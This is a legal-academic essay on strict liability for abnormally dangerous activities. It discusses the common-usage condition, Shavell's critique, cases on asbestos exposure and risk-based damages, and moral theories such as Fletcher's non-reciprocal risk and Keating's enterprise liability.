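Washington had been one of Shugerman's three holdouts, but in *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972) its highest court reversed the verdict and sent the case back for a jury to decide only the damages. Justice Hale emphasized the combination of a volatile liquid, a huge quantity and highway speed. He reasoned that reasonable care could not guard against hidden defects in the metal, faults in the road or other people's negligence. He added that a gasoline fire tends to destroy evidence of its cause, so a victim who had to prove negligence would often lose a good case.

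Two parts of this reasoning now look weak. Hale said that hauling gasoline met every factor, but he never discussed common usage, and earlier in the opinion he had described the activity as no more unusual than collecting water. His argument about lost evidence also doesn't fully support his conclusion. Simons explains that the drafters of the 2010 version thought courts could deal with lost evidence by letting a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself. Hale had already ruled that Siegler's jury should have been allowed to do that.

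Twelve years later, in *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.* (1984), the same court refused to extend the rule to gas pipes. In 1978, Mark Brown tried to light an oil stove and ignited natural gas that had leaked from a pipe several blocks away and travelled under the frozen ground to his house. A crew laying telephone cable had allegedly damaged the pipe seven years before. The majority conceded that gas is highly dangerous but held that reasonable care and safety regulation could deal with the danger.

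To reach that result, the majority had to interpret the factor on whether care can eliminate "the risk". Nobody can remove every chance of a leak, so if the phrase meant all risk, almost any activity would satisfy the factor. The majority read it as referring to the high degree of risk listed earlier. An activity therefore escapes strict liability if care can reduce the risk until it is no longer high, but the court did not say how low that is. The three dissenters thought gas and gasoline were alike because both are safe while contained and beyond anyone's control once they escape.

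A federal judge in Virginia relied on this reading in *Arlington Forest Associates v. Exxon Corp.* (1991), where gasoline had allegedly leaked from old tanks under a filling station. The landowner argued that the relevant activity was storing gasoline in worn-out tanks, which no amount of care could make safe. Judge Ellis replied that this argument would let a plaintiff turn any negligence claim into a strict liability claim. Driving a car is safe enough with reasonable care, he wrote, but nobody can make "driving too fast" safe except by slowing down. Judges should therefore consider the activity as people normally carry it on, and treat the use of worn-out tanks as a question of negligence.

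### Acrylonitrile on the railway

The best-known attempt to find a single purpose behind the 1977 factors is Judge Richard Posner's opinion in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). The chemical manufacturer American Cyanamid had loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid, into a leased tank car in Louisiana and sent it towards New Jersey. Workers at a switching yard in a Chicago suburb found the liquid pouring from the car's bottom outlet. The authorities evacuated nearby homes, and the state ordered the small railway that ran the yard to clean up, at a cost of about $981,000. The railway sued American Cyanamid, and the trial judge held the company strictly liable.

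Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, started from negligence as the ordinary rule. If reasonable care can prevent an accident, negligence gives people enough reason to take that care, and strict liability is unnecessary. But some accidents happen however careful people are. The only way to reduce them is to move the activity, change it or do less of it, and strict liability gives whoever is responsible for the activity a reason to consider these options.

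On this reading, each factor helps show how useful it would be to give people a reason to move an activity or do less of it. If the risk and the potential harm are great, there is more to gain from moving or cutting back. A crowded location suggests that the activity could move somewhere safer. An uncommon activity can't be presumed to be highly valuable, so society may lose little if people do less of it. Posner's model was an 1822 New York case about a balloonist who landed in a vegetable garden, drawing a crowd that trampled the crops. No amount of care could have controlled where the balloon landed, ballooning was rare and had little value, and the city was a bad place for it.

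Judge Posner found that the acrylonitrile leaked because someone had failed to maintain or check the tank car's outlet, not because of any property of the chemical, which does not corrode tank cars. A negligence claim could deal with that failure, and unlike the accident in Siegler, the leak had not destroyed the evidence. He argued that the activity itself must be abnormally dangerous, and that transporting a chemical does not qualify just because the chemical is toxic.

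Rerouting offered little safety benefit either. Railway lines meet in cities, so a train that avoided cities would travel further, perhaps on worse track, and might have more accidents. Carriers were also better placed than shippers to choose routes. Acrylonitrile was the 53rd most hazardous of the 125 dangerous materials that American railways carried in the greatest volume. If its shipper were strictly liable, shippers of the 52 more hazardous materials would be too. The court sent the case back for trial on negligence alone.

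Posner's argument is weakest where it generalizes from one accident to the whole activity. Carelessness caused this leak, but that does not show how many leaks would remain if every company along the line took reasonable care. A shipper also can't do much about the carelessness of strangers a thousand miles away, so from its side their mistakes look like a risk that its own care cannot remove. Hale had counted other people's negligence among the dangers of hauling gasoline. The 2010 Restatement favours Posner on this point because it requires a judge to assume that all actors are careful. An activity that is dangerous only when others are careless therefore does not qualify as abnormally dangerous.

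The drafters of that version nevertheless disliked his opinion. As Simons reports, they criticised it for leaving out every ethical argument for strict liability.

### What makes an activity common

Driving shows why the common-usage condition matters. American motor vehicles killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists in 2015, and careful driving would not have prevented every one of those deaths, although Judge Ellis thought driving was safe enough with reasonable care. Under the 1938 and 2010 Restatements, a court does not have to decide whether he was right, because nearly everybody drives and activities in common usage are excluded whatever their risk. Under the 1977 Restatement, common usage is only one factor, but in practice the result has been the same.

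For most other activities, it is less obvious whether they are in common usage. The 1977 comments define common usage as what "the great mass of mankind" or many people in the community customarily do. In *Langan v. Valicopters* (1977), Washington's highest court held a helicopter company liable for pesticide that drifted onto an organic farm and cost the farmers their certification. The court accepted that crop dusting was widespread in the Yakima Valley but decided it was not common because few aircraft did it, about 287 in 1975. Judge Ellis accepted that few people store gasoline in commercial tanks but found the activity common because every town has filling stations. Unlike the Washington court, he counted the places where an activity occurs rather than the people who carry it on. In *New Meadows*, the court found a single utility's pipes common because some 160 million people used gas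 at home.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts define common activities so broadly that few activities are clearly uncommon. Courts have treated operating a dam, setting off fireworks displays, transporting hazardous substances and, in some states, spraying pesticides as common. He suspects that crane operators avoid strict liability for the same reason, though cranes can drop loads on passers-by and seem about as dangerous as blasting.

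### Shavell's case against the condition

Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, would keep the requirement that the activity be dangerous but abolish the requirement that it be uncommon. He argues that strict liability makes people take precautions that a court could not check under negligence, and makes them do less of the dangerous activity. In his view, these effects on a blasting firm would be the same whether it was the only one in town or one of fifty.

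He also states the point formally. Let each actor A expose a separate group of people G to risk under a liability rule r. Total welfare is then

W = F₁(A₁, G₁, r₁) + F₂(A₂, G₂, r₂) + … + Fₙ(Aₙ, Gₙ, rₙ)

where each F is the welfare of one actor and the people that actor endangers. If strict liability raises F₁, it raises W, whatever the other actors do and whatever rules apply to them. The number of actors therefore has no bearing on which rule is best for any of them.

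The conclusion holds only if the terms are separate. In a collision between two cars, each driver may be both injurer and victim, and the risk depends on how many others are on the road. Shavell leaves such collisions out of his proposal and would make drivers strictly liable only to pedestrians and cyclists. The separation is more plausible in those cases, though not perfect, since heavy traffic changes how everyone behaves.

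If Shavell is right, the exemption for common activities also does the most harm where strict liability could prevent the most accidents. Suppose keeping a poisonous snake is as dangerous to the neighbours as driving is to cyclists. American law makes the few snake owners strictly liable and exempts the millions of drivers. Shavell points out that holding the drivers strictly liable instead would prevent more accidents, though he would hold both groups strictly liable.

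### Other countries

Shavell found no other country that restricts strict liability to uncommon activities. He looked at the law of France, Germany, Brazil, China, Egypt, Japan, Mexico, Russia and a number of other European countries. French courts hold people strictly liable for harm done by almost any object under their control. The decisive case, in 1930, involved a department store's delivery truck that had hit a girl. In Germany, as in France, drivers are usually strictly liable to pedestrians and cyclists who were not at fault.

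The comparison is less one-sided than it appears. Shavell notes that the German and Japanese codes rest mainly on fault, so judges there seldom face the choice that American judges do. His account of England is the most doubtful part. He relies on Lord Goff's remark in the tannery case that a use does not become natural just because it is common in an industry. But in the burst-pipe case of 2003, which Shavell does not discuss among his leading English cases, Lord Bingham required the defendant's use of his land to be extraordinary and unusual for its time and place. That is close to the American condition, though English judges apply it to a use of land rather than an activity in general.

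According to Shavell, the advisers who drafted the 1938 Restatement invented the condition that an activity be uncommon. He found no such rule in earlier cases or writing, and suggests that they wanted a convenient way to keep strict liability narrow. The main American textbooks of the time contained almost nothing about preventing accidents. Shavell may be too harsh on the drafters, since Lord Moulton had already limited *Rylands* to a "special use" of land in 1913. But Moulton was explaining what counted as a non-natural use, and he did not exempt common activities that were highly dangerous.

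### The case for keeping it

The usual defence of limiting strict liability to uncommon activities is that extending it to common ones would discourage useful activities. Shavell replies that someone who stops an activity because he has to pay for its harm must have valued it at less than the harm, so society is better off when he stops.

This is persuasive unless the activity also benefits people who pay nothing for it. In Shavell's example, a blasting job causes $5,000 of expected harm and brings the community $1,000 of benefits that the firm cannot charge for. Ideally the firm would pay $4,000. Strict liability charges it $5,000 and negligence charges it nothing, so strict liability comes closer. If the outside benefits were $4,000, the ideal charge would be $1,000 and negligence would be closer. Shavell's solution is to combine strict liability with a subsidy equal to the outside benefits,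 but a court cannot order one. The defenders of the condition therefore have a point when the benefits to others are large and no subsidy exists.

Posner and William Landes defended the condition differently. They assumed that people value common activities too highly to give them up, so strict liability would change little. Shavell answers that an activity's total value does not show how much each person who does it values it. Someone who keeps a snake may love it as much as another person loves a poodle. Most people also choose how much of an activity to do, not just whether to do it. A driver who would never give up her car might still skip a trip on a wet night.

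Another defence of the common-usage condition is that people learn to protect themselves from familiar dangers, such as by keeping away from a neighbour with a hedge trimmer. Shavell agrees, but points out that this makes the activity less dangerous, so it would already fail the requirement that it be highly dangerous. The common-usage condition matters only for activities that remain highly dangerous after everyone has taken care.

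The drafters of the 2010 version relied mostly on fairness. They argued that when most people do something, they impose its risks on each other. They also thought that once an activity "has become common and normal", there is less reason to doubt that it is acceptable at all. Neither point fits pipelines or railways, which a few companies run and whose neighbours impose no similar danger on those companies. Simons, who is more sympathetic to the drafters than Shavell, also concluded that their reasons support broader strict liability than the rules they wrote.

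The common-usage condition can also remove an activity from strict liability as it spreads. Frontier AI, for example, might qualify as abnormally dangerous while only a few firms use it, but no longer qualify once it is widely used. Victims would then lose the protection of strict liability just as accidents became more frequent, even if each use was as dangerous as before.

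## Why the law compensates harm but rarely risk alone

Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but she must still prove that the activity harmed her body or property, and that the harm was of the kind that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Someone who was exposed to the danger but suffered no such harm normally recovers nothing.

### Causation and the right kind of harm

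A claimant must usually prove causation on the balance of probability, meaning that the harm more likely than not would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. That can be hard to show even when the blasting took place a hundred feet away. In the Dyers' case, according to the opinion in Open Casebook, the family's own expert agreed that Maine basements often crack over the years because of temperature, groundwater or settling soil. The trial judge threw the claim out, partly because no expert would say that the blasting had caused the damage. But the state's highest court thought the evidence was good enough for a trial. The expert would have expected natural settling to happen before the blasting began, and the family had a video from before the blasting.

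The third requirement is less obvious. In May 1951 the Preston Mill Company began blasting a logging road through hills near North Bend, Washington. B. W. Foster's mink ranch was two and a quarter miles away. A frightened mother mink may kill her kittens during the six weeks they stay with her. After 35 or 40 kittens had died, the ranch manager warned the company. It cut its normal charge from 19 or 20 sticks of explosive to 14 but kept blasting, because a pause of several weeks would have pushed the logging into another season. A trial judge awarded Foster $1,953.68 for the kittens that died after the warning.

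In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co* (1954), the Washington Supreme Court reversed Foster's award. Judge Hamley accepted that the blasts had frightened the mink, but he held that strict liability for blasting covers only the dangers that make it extraordinarily dangerous, which are direct damage from flying debris and from shocks through the ground or air. Where the mink were kept, the noise and vibration were no worse than the ordinary disturbances of life, and the mink had grown used to a main highway and passing trains. He attributed the loss to their "exceedingly nervous disposition".

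The company knew about the deaths and carried on, so Lord Goff's foreseeability test would not have helped it. The American limit can excuse a defendant from liability for harm that he fully expects. Hamley justified this as policy, quoting the torts scholar William Prosser, who thought that a dangerous enterprise should pay its way but should not be liable for every extreme harm it might cause. Hamley left other claims open, such as trespass, or breach of a state law that required notice before blasting within 1,500 feet of a fur farm at certain times of year. Utah's judges had rejected a similar claim in 1942 on the different ground that the mother mink's own act broke the chain of causation.

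### Defences

Under the 1977 Restatement, a victim who had accepted the danger lost her claim entirely, a defence called assumption of risk. The 2010 version folded this defence into its rule reducing damages for the victim's own fault. Simons points out that part of the old defence survives, because strict liability does not apply to someone who comes into contact with the activity to get some benefit from it. A visitor who pays to watch the quarry's blasting would have to prove negligence if a stone hit her, while the neighbour in her garden would not. The 1977 text also had a section on abnormally sensitive claimants, which would cover Foster's mink.

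Like the English excuses for storms and sabotage, these defences matter only once the victim has shown that she suffered harm.

### Exposure without illness

Toxic exposure is the hardest case for the requirement of harm, because people may know that they have breathed in a poison decades before anyone can tell who will fall ill. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for the Metro-North railroad, spent about an hour of each working day between 1985 and 1988 stripping insulation from pipes, and was often covered in asbestos dust. Medical checkups had found nothing wrong with him, but one of his experts put his added risk of death from cancer or another asbestos disease at 1 to 5 percent, and the other put it at 1 to 3 percent. By comparison, the quarry's neighbour would have to live beside the blasting for a century to reach a 1 percent chance of injury.

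Buckley sued for his fear of cancer and the cost of future checkups under a federal statute that makes railroads liable to their workers for negligence. The railroad admitted negligence, so he did not have to prove it, just as he would not have to under strict liability. He still lost in the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997). Justice Breyer held that a worker could not recover for the distress "unless, and until, he manifests symptoms of a disease".

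Breyer thought judges and juries would struggle to tell serious distress from exaggerated distress, particularly when experts dispute the size of the risk. By one estimate, 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work, so potential liability was enormous and unpredictable. Paying people who were afraid might also leave less money for those who later became ill. Breyer said he did not have answers to these problems, but they had led most American courts to refuse claims by people without disease or symptoms, and he saw no reason to depart from that.

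These arguments are about running a court system, and they do not show that a 5 percent chance of an early death is trivial to impose on someone. They are also weaker for the checkups, whose cost is easier to establish. Buckley asked for $950 a year for 36 years, or $34,200. Breyer replied that it was hard to identify which tests the exposure had made necessary, since doctors recommended some of them anyway. He added that insurance or safety regulations might already cover them. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stevens, would have allowed the claim for checkups.

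### Where courts pay for medical checks

Some states do let healthy people recover the cost of medical monitoring, regular tests to catch a disease early. By 1997 the highest courts of New Jersey, Utah and California had accepted such claims, as had an appeals court in Arizona. These courts were wary of lump-sum awards, which claimants could spend on anything, and the New Jersey and Utah courts suggested that a court-supervised fund pay for the tests instead. In negligence cases, California's court set a stricter test for fear of cancer, for which a healthy person could recover only if she was more likely than not to develop the disease.

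Other courts have rejected monitoring claims. A 2001 Alabama decision relied on *Buckley* to reject one by people who were not ill, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court in *Norfolk v. Ayers*. In New York, heavy smokers over 50 with no diagnosis of lung cancer asked the courts to make Philip Morris pay for chest scans. According to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, the state's highest court turned them down because it considered physical injury a "fundamental" requirement.

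Even where monitoring claims succeed, the money pays for tests, not for the risk itself. Someone with a 5 percent added risk and someone with a 1 percent added risk receive the same amount if their doctors order the same scans. Monitoring also does not help people who face sudden accidents, such as the quarry's neighbour, because no test could warn them of a stray stone.

### Scarred lungs and lost chances

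English judges have been stricter. In *Rothwell* (2007), workers had developed pleural plaques, patches of scarring on the membrane around the lungs, after their employers negligently exposed them to asbestos. Plaques almost never cause symptoms and do not turn into anything worse, but they are evidence of exposure that may cause cancer. The workers argued that the plaques, the risk of future disease and their anxiety about it together amounted to an injury, even if none did alone. Pinsent Masons' *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited (and conjoined cases)* reports that the trial judge agreed and set awards of £4,000, or £7,000 for those who gave up the right to return to court if they fell ill. One man had become clinically depressed after learning he had plaques.

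The Court of Appeal reversed the awards, and the House of Lords unanimously agreed. According to Litigation Letter's *Pleural plaques*, the Lords held that symptomless plaques are not damage for which a person can sue, and that neither the risk of illness nor anxiety about it changes this. In 2009 the Scottish Parliament passed a statute allowing claims for plaques in Scotland. *Rothwell* is still the law in England and Wales, according to the case-summary site LawTeacher.

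A bodily change without symptoms can count as harm if it limits a person's life. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled for factory workers who had become sensitive to platinum salts through exposure at work. They felt nothing, but they would develop an allergy if they went back to the same work. The court reasoned that they had been harmed because they could no longer do certain jobs.

A greater risk of death is not enough to recover damages, even for a patient. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor negligently told a man that a lump under his arm was benign. The delay let his cancer spread and cut his chances of survival, but he could not prove that prompt treatment would probably have saved him. A majority of the House of Lords refused to award damages for the reduced chance.

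### The asbestos exception

In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords came close to treating risk as harm. The case concerned mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, often decades after exposure. A single exposure probably sets it off, and further exposure raises the chance of getting it. If a man breathed asbestos at three workplaces, doctors cannot tell which one gave him the disease. Under the ordinary rule, he could not prove his case against any of the three employers, though one of them had almost certainly caused his disease. The Lords found this unjust and held that an employer who had wrongfully and materially increased the risk could be liable anyway.

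In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords had to decide how much an employer owes when it was responsible for only part of a worker's asbestos exposure. Mr Barker had died of mesothelioma in 1996. He had worked with asbestos for six weeks in 1958 for a company that was now insolvent, for about six months in 1962 for a firm that later became part of Corus, and for short periods as a self-employed plasterer. The lower courts had held Corus liable for full damages, less 20 percent for his own carelessness while self-employed.

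Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if an employer is liable for creating a risk, the damage he has caused is that risk. A disease is indivisible, but chances can be divided, just as someone who buys a whole book of raffle tickets has a larger chance of winning than someone who buys one. Each employer should therefore pay in proportion to the risk he had created:

employer's payment = total damages × (employer's share of the risk ÷ total risk)

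A practical way to measure each employer's share would be the time the worker spent there, adjusted for the intensity of exposure and the type of asbestos. In one of two cases the Lords heard alongside Barker's, the solvent employers accounted for 42.5 percent of the exposure, so on that measure the family would get 42.5 percent of its losses. In the other, insolvent companies with insolvent insurers accounted for 83.22 percent of the exposure, so the family would get less than 17 percent.

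Yet nobody could claim for the risk alone. Lord Hoffmann held that the exception applied only when the worker had contracted the disease, and Lord Scott, who agreed with him, said that a worker who stayed healthy had no claim for the trauma of running the risk. Corus's lawyer had avoided describing the damage as a risk because he did not want to suggest that healthy people could sue.

Lord Rodger, who dissented on how to divide the damages, pressed this inconsistency. If the risk were the damage, a worker would suffer it on the day he breathed the dust and should be able to sue before falling ill. Lord Rodger argued that the judges in *Fairchild* had held employers liable for the disease itself and had only relaxed the proof of causation. He also objected that the ruling moved the cost of insolvent employers from other wrongdoers to the victims, and doubted that judges should be "throwing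 this lifeline to wrongdoers and their insurers". His account better explains why a worker must fall ill before he can sue, though Lord Hoffmann's is easier to defend as a way of dividing the damages among firms that may have done no harm.

Parliament reversed the financial result within months. Section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006* makes each responsible employer liable for all the damage from mesothelioma, with a right to recover contributions from any other responsible employers that are still solvent. But the Act applies only where the victim has contracted the disease, so exposed workers who remain healthy receive nothing under it.

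The Act also leaves *Barker* in force for other diseases. In *Heneghan* (2016), the Court of Appeal extended the relaxed rule on causation to lung cancer from asbestos but, as At Work Partnership reports, made each employer pay only its share. Lord Hoffmann limited the relaxed rule to cases where the possible causes work by the same mechanism, withdrawing his earlier view that the mechanism need not be the same.

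American courts had already used a similar method for DES, a drug that pregnant women took and that injured some of their daughters years later. About 300 companies had made it, and few daughters could prove which one had supplied their mothers. Courts in California and New York made each manufacturer pay according to its share of the market. The daughters who sued had been injured, and the only doubt was which company was responsible.

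### Stopping an activity before anyone is hurt

English lawyers call an injunction against harm that has not yet happened *quia timet*, Latin for "because he fears". In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper maker who needed clean river water sued to stop an alkali manufacturer from piling up chemical waste upstream. The judge required proof that the danger was imminent and that the damage would be very substantial, perhaps irreparable. He refused the order because careful management might keep the waste out of the river, but he left the paper maker free to sue again if the danger became more pressing.

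Later judges have avoided setting a fixed probability. In *Hooper v Rogers* (1975), a man had cut into a slope near his neighbour's farmhouse, and erosion was likely to undermine the house eventually. The Court of Appeal said that the necessary degree of probability depended on what was just in the circumstances, and upheld an award of £750 in place of an order to repair the slope. The farmhouse was still undamaged, so this is one of the rare cases in which a court awarded money before the harm occurred. But the court acted on a real probability that the house would lose its support, and the neighbour could have obtained an injunction instead.

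American courts also ordinarily require a high probability of harm before they will stop an activity that has not yet injured anyone. The main question in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) was whether to close a hazardous-waste landfill above an abandoned coal mine before the waste had injured anyone. The Illinois Supreme Court found the danger sufficiently likely and upheld an order to close the site and remove the waste. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought courts should accept a lower probability of harm the more severe that harm would be. Otherwise, he argued, someone could continue a potentially catastrophic activity until disaster was almost certain.

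Ryan's approach would suit rare disasters much better, but no other judge joined his opinion. Under the ordinary standard, a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of injury would not be enough for the quarry's neighbour to have the blasting stopped. She would have a stronger case if she complained of the noise and shaking she already suffers.

### What people at risk receive

The official comment on the 1977 Restatement, which Simons quotes, bases strict liability on the principle that whoever creates an abnormal risk for his own purposes has to make good the harm "when it does in fact occur". Philosophers dispute whether the risk itself wrongs the people exposed to it, but courts applying this rule do not have to answer that question.

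Before an accident, the neighbour has no say in whether the blasting goes ahead. She is not paid for the risk, even though the owner's expected cost of $100 a year may appear in his accounts or his insurance premium. Her right to be paid if she is hurt does resemble a free insurance policy, which under negligence she would have to buy herself for $100 a year plus the insurer's costs. But compensation makes up for lost money better than for lost health, and if a stone kills her, it goes to her family.

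## Moral arguments for making careful people pay

A quarry owner may drill properly, lay blasting mats and sound the siren, and a stone may still hit a neighbour. If nobody can name a further precaution worth its cost, the owner can fairly ask what he did wrong. Many lawyers have sided with him. In 1908 the legal scholar James Barr Ames praised negligence as an ethical standard that had replaced the "unmoral" one of acting at one's peril. Economists answer that making the owner pay improves his incentives, which may be a good reason for the rule but does not show that he owes this particular neighbour anything. Since the late 1950s several lawyers and philosophers have tried to show that he does.

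### Unequal risks

George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) makes the best-known argument. It starts from a principle, modelled on John Rawls's first principle of justice, that everyone has a right to as much security from harm as is compatible with the same security for everybody else. Neighbours inevitably endanger each other a little with their dogs, barbecues and cars. If those risks are roughly equal, nobody is less secure than anybody else, and whoever gets hurt has to bear the loss. But someone may impose a risk on his neighbours that is greater than the risks they impose on him, and of a different order. Fletcher called this a non-reciprocal risk and held that anyone it injures has a right to compensation.

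He did not conclude that the neighbour is entitled to have the blasting stopped, because a community may need some of its members to carry more risk than others. Compensation is then a "surrogate" for the security she lacks, and tort law protects her by "taxing, but not prohibiting" the quarry.

Fletcher thought that this principle lay behind most of the old strict liability cases. A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no comparable danger to him, so he is strictly liable if he crashes on them. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other equally, so one who survives a collision has to prove that the other was careless to recover damages. If Rylands had built his reservoir in a district full of mills and reservoirs, Fletcher would have left the victim to bear the loss. Strict liability between people who endanger each other equally would only replace each one's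 risk of injury with a risk of having to pay.

The common-usage condition follows fairly naturally from Fletcher's principle. An activity that few people carry on, such as blasting, is likely to impose risks on neighbours who impose no similar risks in return, while drivers share the risks of ordinary driving. A driver who speeds imposes more risk on other drivers than they impose on him, so on this view negligence is also a kind of non-reciprocal risk. But the principle does not fit American law perfectly. Fletcher counted motoring among the activities that impose non-reciprocal risks on outsiders, and a pedestrian who never drives poses far less danger to motorists than they pose to her. His principle would therefore make careful drivers pay for injuring her, as Shavell would on economic grounds.

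In Fletcher's scheme, a court must ask both whether the injured person has a right to compensation and whether it is fair to make this defendant pay. The defendant may have an excuse if he acted under compulsion or could not have known of the danger. Fletcher read the Utah mink case this way, because the blasters could not have anticipated what the mothers would do. Blasters rarely have such an excuse for flying rock, because they choose the work and know its usual dangers. The operator of a new technology might have one more often, and the victim would then get no compensation despite having a right to it.

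Fletcher replied to Ames that negligence treats innocent people as expendable, citing two opinions by Chief Justice Shaw of Massachusetts. In 1850 Shaw ruled that a man who had hit a bystander in the eye while separating two fighting dogs was liable only if he had lacked ordinary care. In 1844 he had justified convicting a Mrs Mash of bigamy to help deter others, though she sincerely believed that her missing husband was dead. Both rulings put a loss on a blameless person for the good of everyone else. On this reading, punishing an innocent person resembles refusing to compensate an innocent victim, and has little in common with making a blaster pay. Fletcher later described his own principle as Kantian and its rival as utilitarian in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986).

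The comparison is effective against people who think fault liability is morally neutral. It is less effective against the quarry owner, who is also blameless and about to lose $1 million. Fletcher has to show that the unequal risk distinguishes the owner from his neighbour, so he must be able to say when risks are unequal.

Fletcher admitted that it is hard to judge which risks are reciprocal. If one man keeps a dog and his neighbour keeps a cat, their risks presumably cancel out. It is less clear how to compare a motorist's risks with a cyclist's, or those of street baseball with those of shooting quail in nearby woods. It is also unclear whether half a district imposes a non-reciprocal risk on the other half by spraying its crops from the air. Fletcher considered treating every risk as non-reciprocal for people who do not take part in the activity. But no two people do exactly the same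 things, so somebody would still have to sort activities into kinds, and he accepted that this takes judgment. He replied that the usual method of weighing a risk's costs and benefits is no more exact, because lawyers can add them up only by leaving out the consequences they call unforeseeable.

Other critics doubt that the inequality matters at all. Slavny's *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* considers fairness, standing and causation as moral bases for Fletcher's principle and finds none compelling. He argues that two considerations override it: how far either party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Suppose a rescue helicopter flies low over a village to collect a sick villager and its downdraught breaks her window. She posed no danger to the crew, but it would be odd for her to demand payment on that ground when they came for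 her sake. Fletcher's defenders could confine his principle to outsiders who gain nothing from the risk. That would match the 2010 Restatement, which denies strict liability to people who approach a danger for their own benefit, but it would also concede much of Slavny's point.

Jules Coleman, a philosopher of law, based the duty to pay on the loss rather than on a comparison of risks. Simons (1992) explains in *Jules Coleman and Corrective Justice in Tort Law* that, for Coleman, an injurer must repair the "wrongful" losses he causes, which may come from unjustifiable conduct or from a wrong done to the victim. On this view, an unequal risk does not by itself create a duty to pay. Fletcher could answer that the inequality is the wrong, because it violates the neighbour's right to equal security. But then the quarry owner wrongs her on the first day he blasts, even though Fletcher would make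 him pay only if a stone hits her. Lord Rodger saw the same difficulty in Lord Hoffmann's idea that employers who exposed workers to asbestos had damaged them by creating a risk.

### Acting on condition of payment

A different argument starts from a storm on Lake Superior on 27 November 1905. The steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when the wind rose to 50 miles an hour. The crew finished at about ten in the evening, but by then no tug would tow the ship away. They kept it tied to the dock, replacing each line as it broke or wore through, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves lifted the ship and threw it against the dock, and a jury put the damage to the dock at $500.

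In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), a majority of the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that the captain had shown good seamanship and that leaving the dock would have been reckless, but still held the shipowner liable. The owner would have owed nothing if the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, or if the lines had parted without anyone's negligence. But this crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. Justice O'Brien compared them to a starving man who does no moral wrong by taking food and yet should pay for it when he can. He also argued that if the crew had used a valuable cable lying on the dock, its owner could undoubtedly have recovered the price.

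Justice Lewis dissented, joined by one colleague. He thought someone who builds a dock and contracts with ships to use it accepts the risk that a storm will trap one there. He also found it strange that liability should depend on whether the lines were replaced. By the majority's reasoning, he argued, the shipowner would have owed nothing if the original lines had held, so the captain would have been better off using the strongest ones from the start.

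The Harvard law professor Robert Keeton drew a general theory from cases like this in *Conditional Fault in the Law of Torts* (1959). On his theory, some conduct is blameless only if the person who does it pays for the damage. The quarry owner is entitled to blast if he compensates the people he injures, but he is at fault if he blasts without being prepared to compensate them.

American nuisance law contains a rule much like this. Under a 1979 section of the Restatement, a business that knowingly causes serious harm to neighbouring land can be unreasonable even if its work is worth more than the harm. As Simons points out, the business is at fault for carrying on without paying. But the rule applies only if the business could feasibly continue after paying for the harm and for similar harm to others. It therefore exempts a business that could not pay and continue, although on Keeton's theory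 that business has the weakest claim to carry on.

Someone might object that Keeton's argument is circular. If careful blasting followed by payment is innocent, the owner's only fault is failing to pay, and that is a fault only if he owed the money, which is what the argument was meant to show. In his article on Coleman, Simons describes a form of conditional fault that partly avoids this problem, a duty to provide assurance in advance that one will be able to pay. A quarry owner with no savings and no insurance would breach that duty when he lit the first fuse, even if he never hurt anyone. The duty still needs a justification, but it governs how he runs a dangerous activity, not just what he owes after an accident.

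According to Simons, society may want an injurer not to act at all, to act and pay, or to act without paying. Conditional fault applies in the second case. Simons does not think that every strict liability rule rests on conditional fault, and he would explain some without any reference to fault.

Blasting also differs from Vincent's case, in which the captain chose to sacrifice a particular dock to save a more valuable ship, and the damage was close to certain. The quarry owner does not use his neighbour's body to save anything, and he will probably never hit her. Courts have not always demanded payment when someone merely puts others at risk to save himself. In a 1941 New York case, a cab driver threatened by a gunman jumped out of his moving cab, which ran on towards a crowd of pedestrians. The court did not hold him liable to the people the cab hurt. Fletcher classed this as an excuse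 because nobody can fairly expect a man to sit still with a gun pointed at him, but a captain in a gale does not have much choice either.

Fletcher preferred to explain the Duluth case by unequal risk, because the ship threatened the dock in a way that the dock did not threaten the ship. He conceded that the case did not entirely fit his theory. A shipowner and a dock owner can bargain, and the dock owner could charge more for mooring in the storm season, but the quarry's neighbour has no similar way to charge for the risk.

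### Putting the cost where the profit goes

Gregory Keating, a law professor, argues that tort law should fairly divide both the benefits and the injuries that risky activities produce. Under negligence, the quarry's owner and customers keep the gains from careful blasting, while the person who happens to be hit bears the whole loss. Keating proposes enterprise liability, under which a business pays for the injuries characteristic of its activity. Simons quotes Keating's maxim that those who profit from imposing risks should bear the cost of the resulting accidents.

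The cost need not ruin anyone. The owner's expected liability is $100 a year. If he sells 10,000 tonnes of stone a year, he can recover it by adding a cent to the price of each tonne. The people who use the stone then pay for the injuries, so no one person has to bear a $1 million loss because of bad luck.

People other than the blaster also profit from blasting, because it makes buildings cheaper for everybody, perhaps including the neighbour, whose house may stand on the quarry's stone. Simons warns that if such indirect gains count, the argument from profit can no longer single out particular activities for strict liability. Counting only direct gains also gives awkward results. A dog's owner gets companionship that the person it bites does not share, yet many American states do not hold the owner strictly liable for a first bite. Simons thinks it helps to separate how valuable an activity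 is from how widely people share its benefits, but admits that the line is hard to draw.

Keating's better reply is that if everyone gains from the stone, that is a reason for everyone to pay the extra cent, not for one neighbour to bear the loss. But the quarry need not be the one to pay, since the government could compensate her out of taxes, as New Zealand does for accidents in general. Coleman accepted that a public scheme that fully compensated victims would not violate corrective justice, the duty of an injurer to repair the loss he has wrongfully caused. Simons found this surprising, since Coleman had insisted that the duty falls on the injurer himself.

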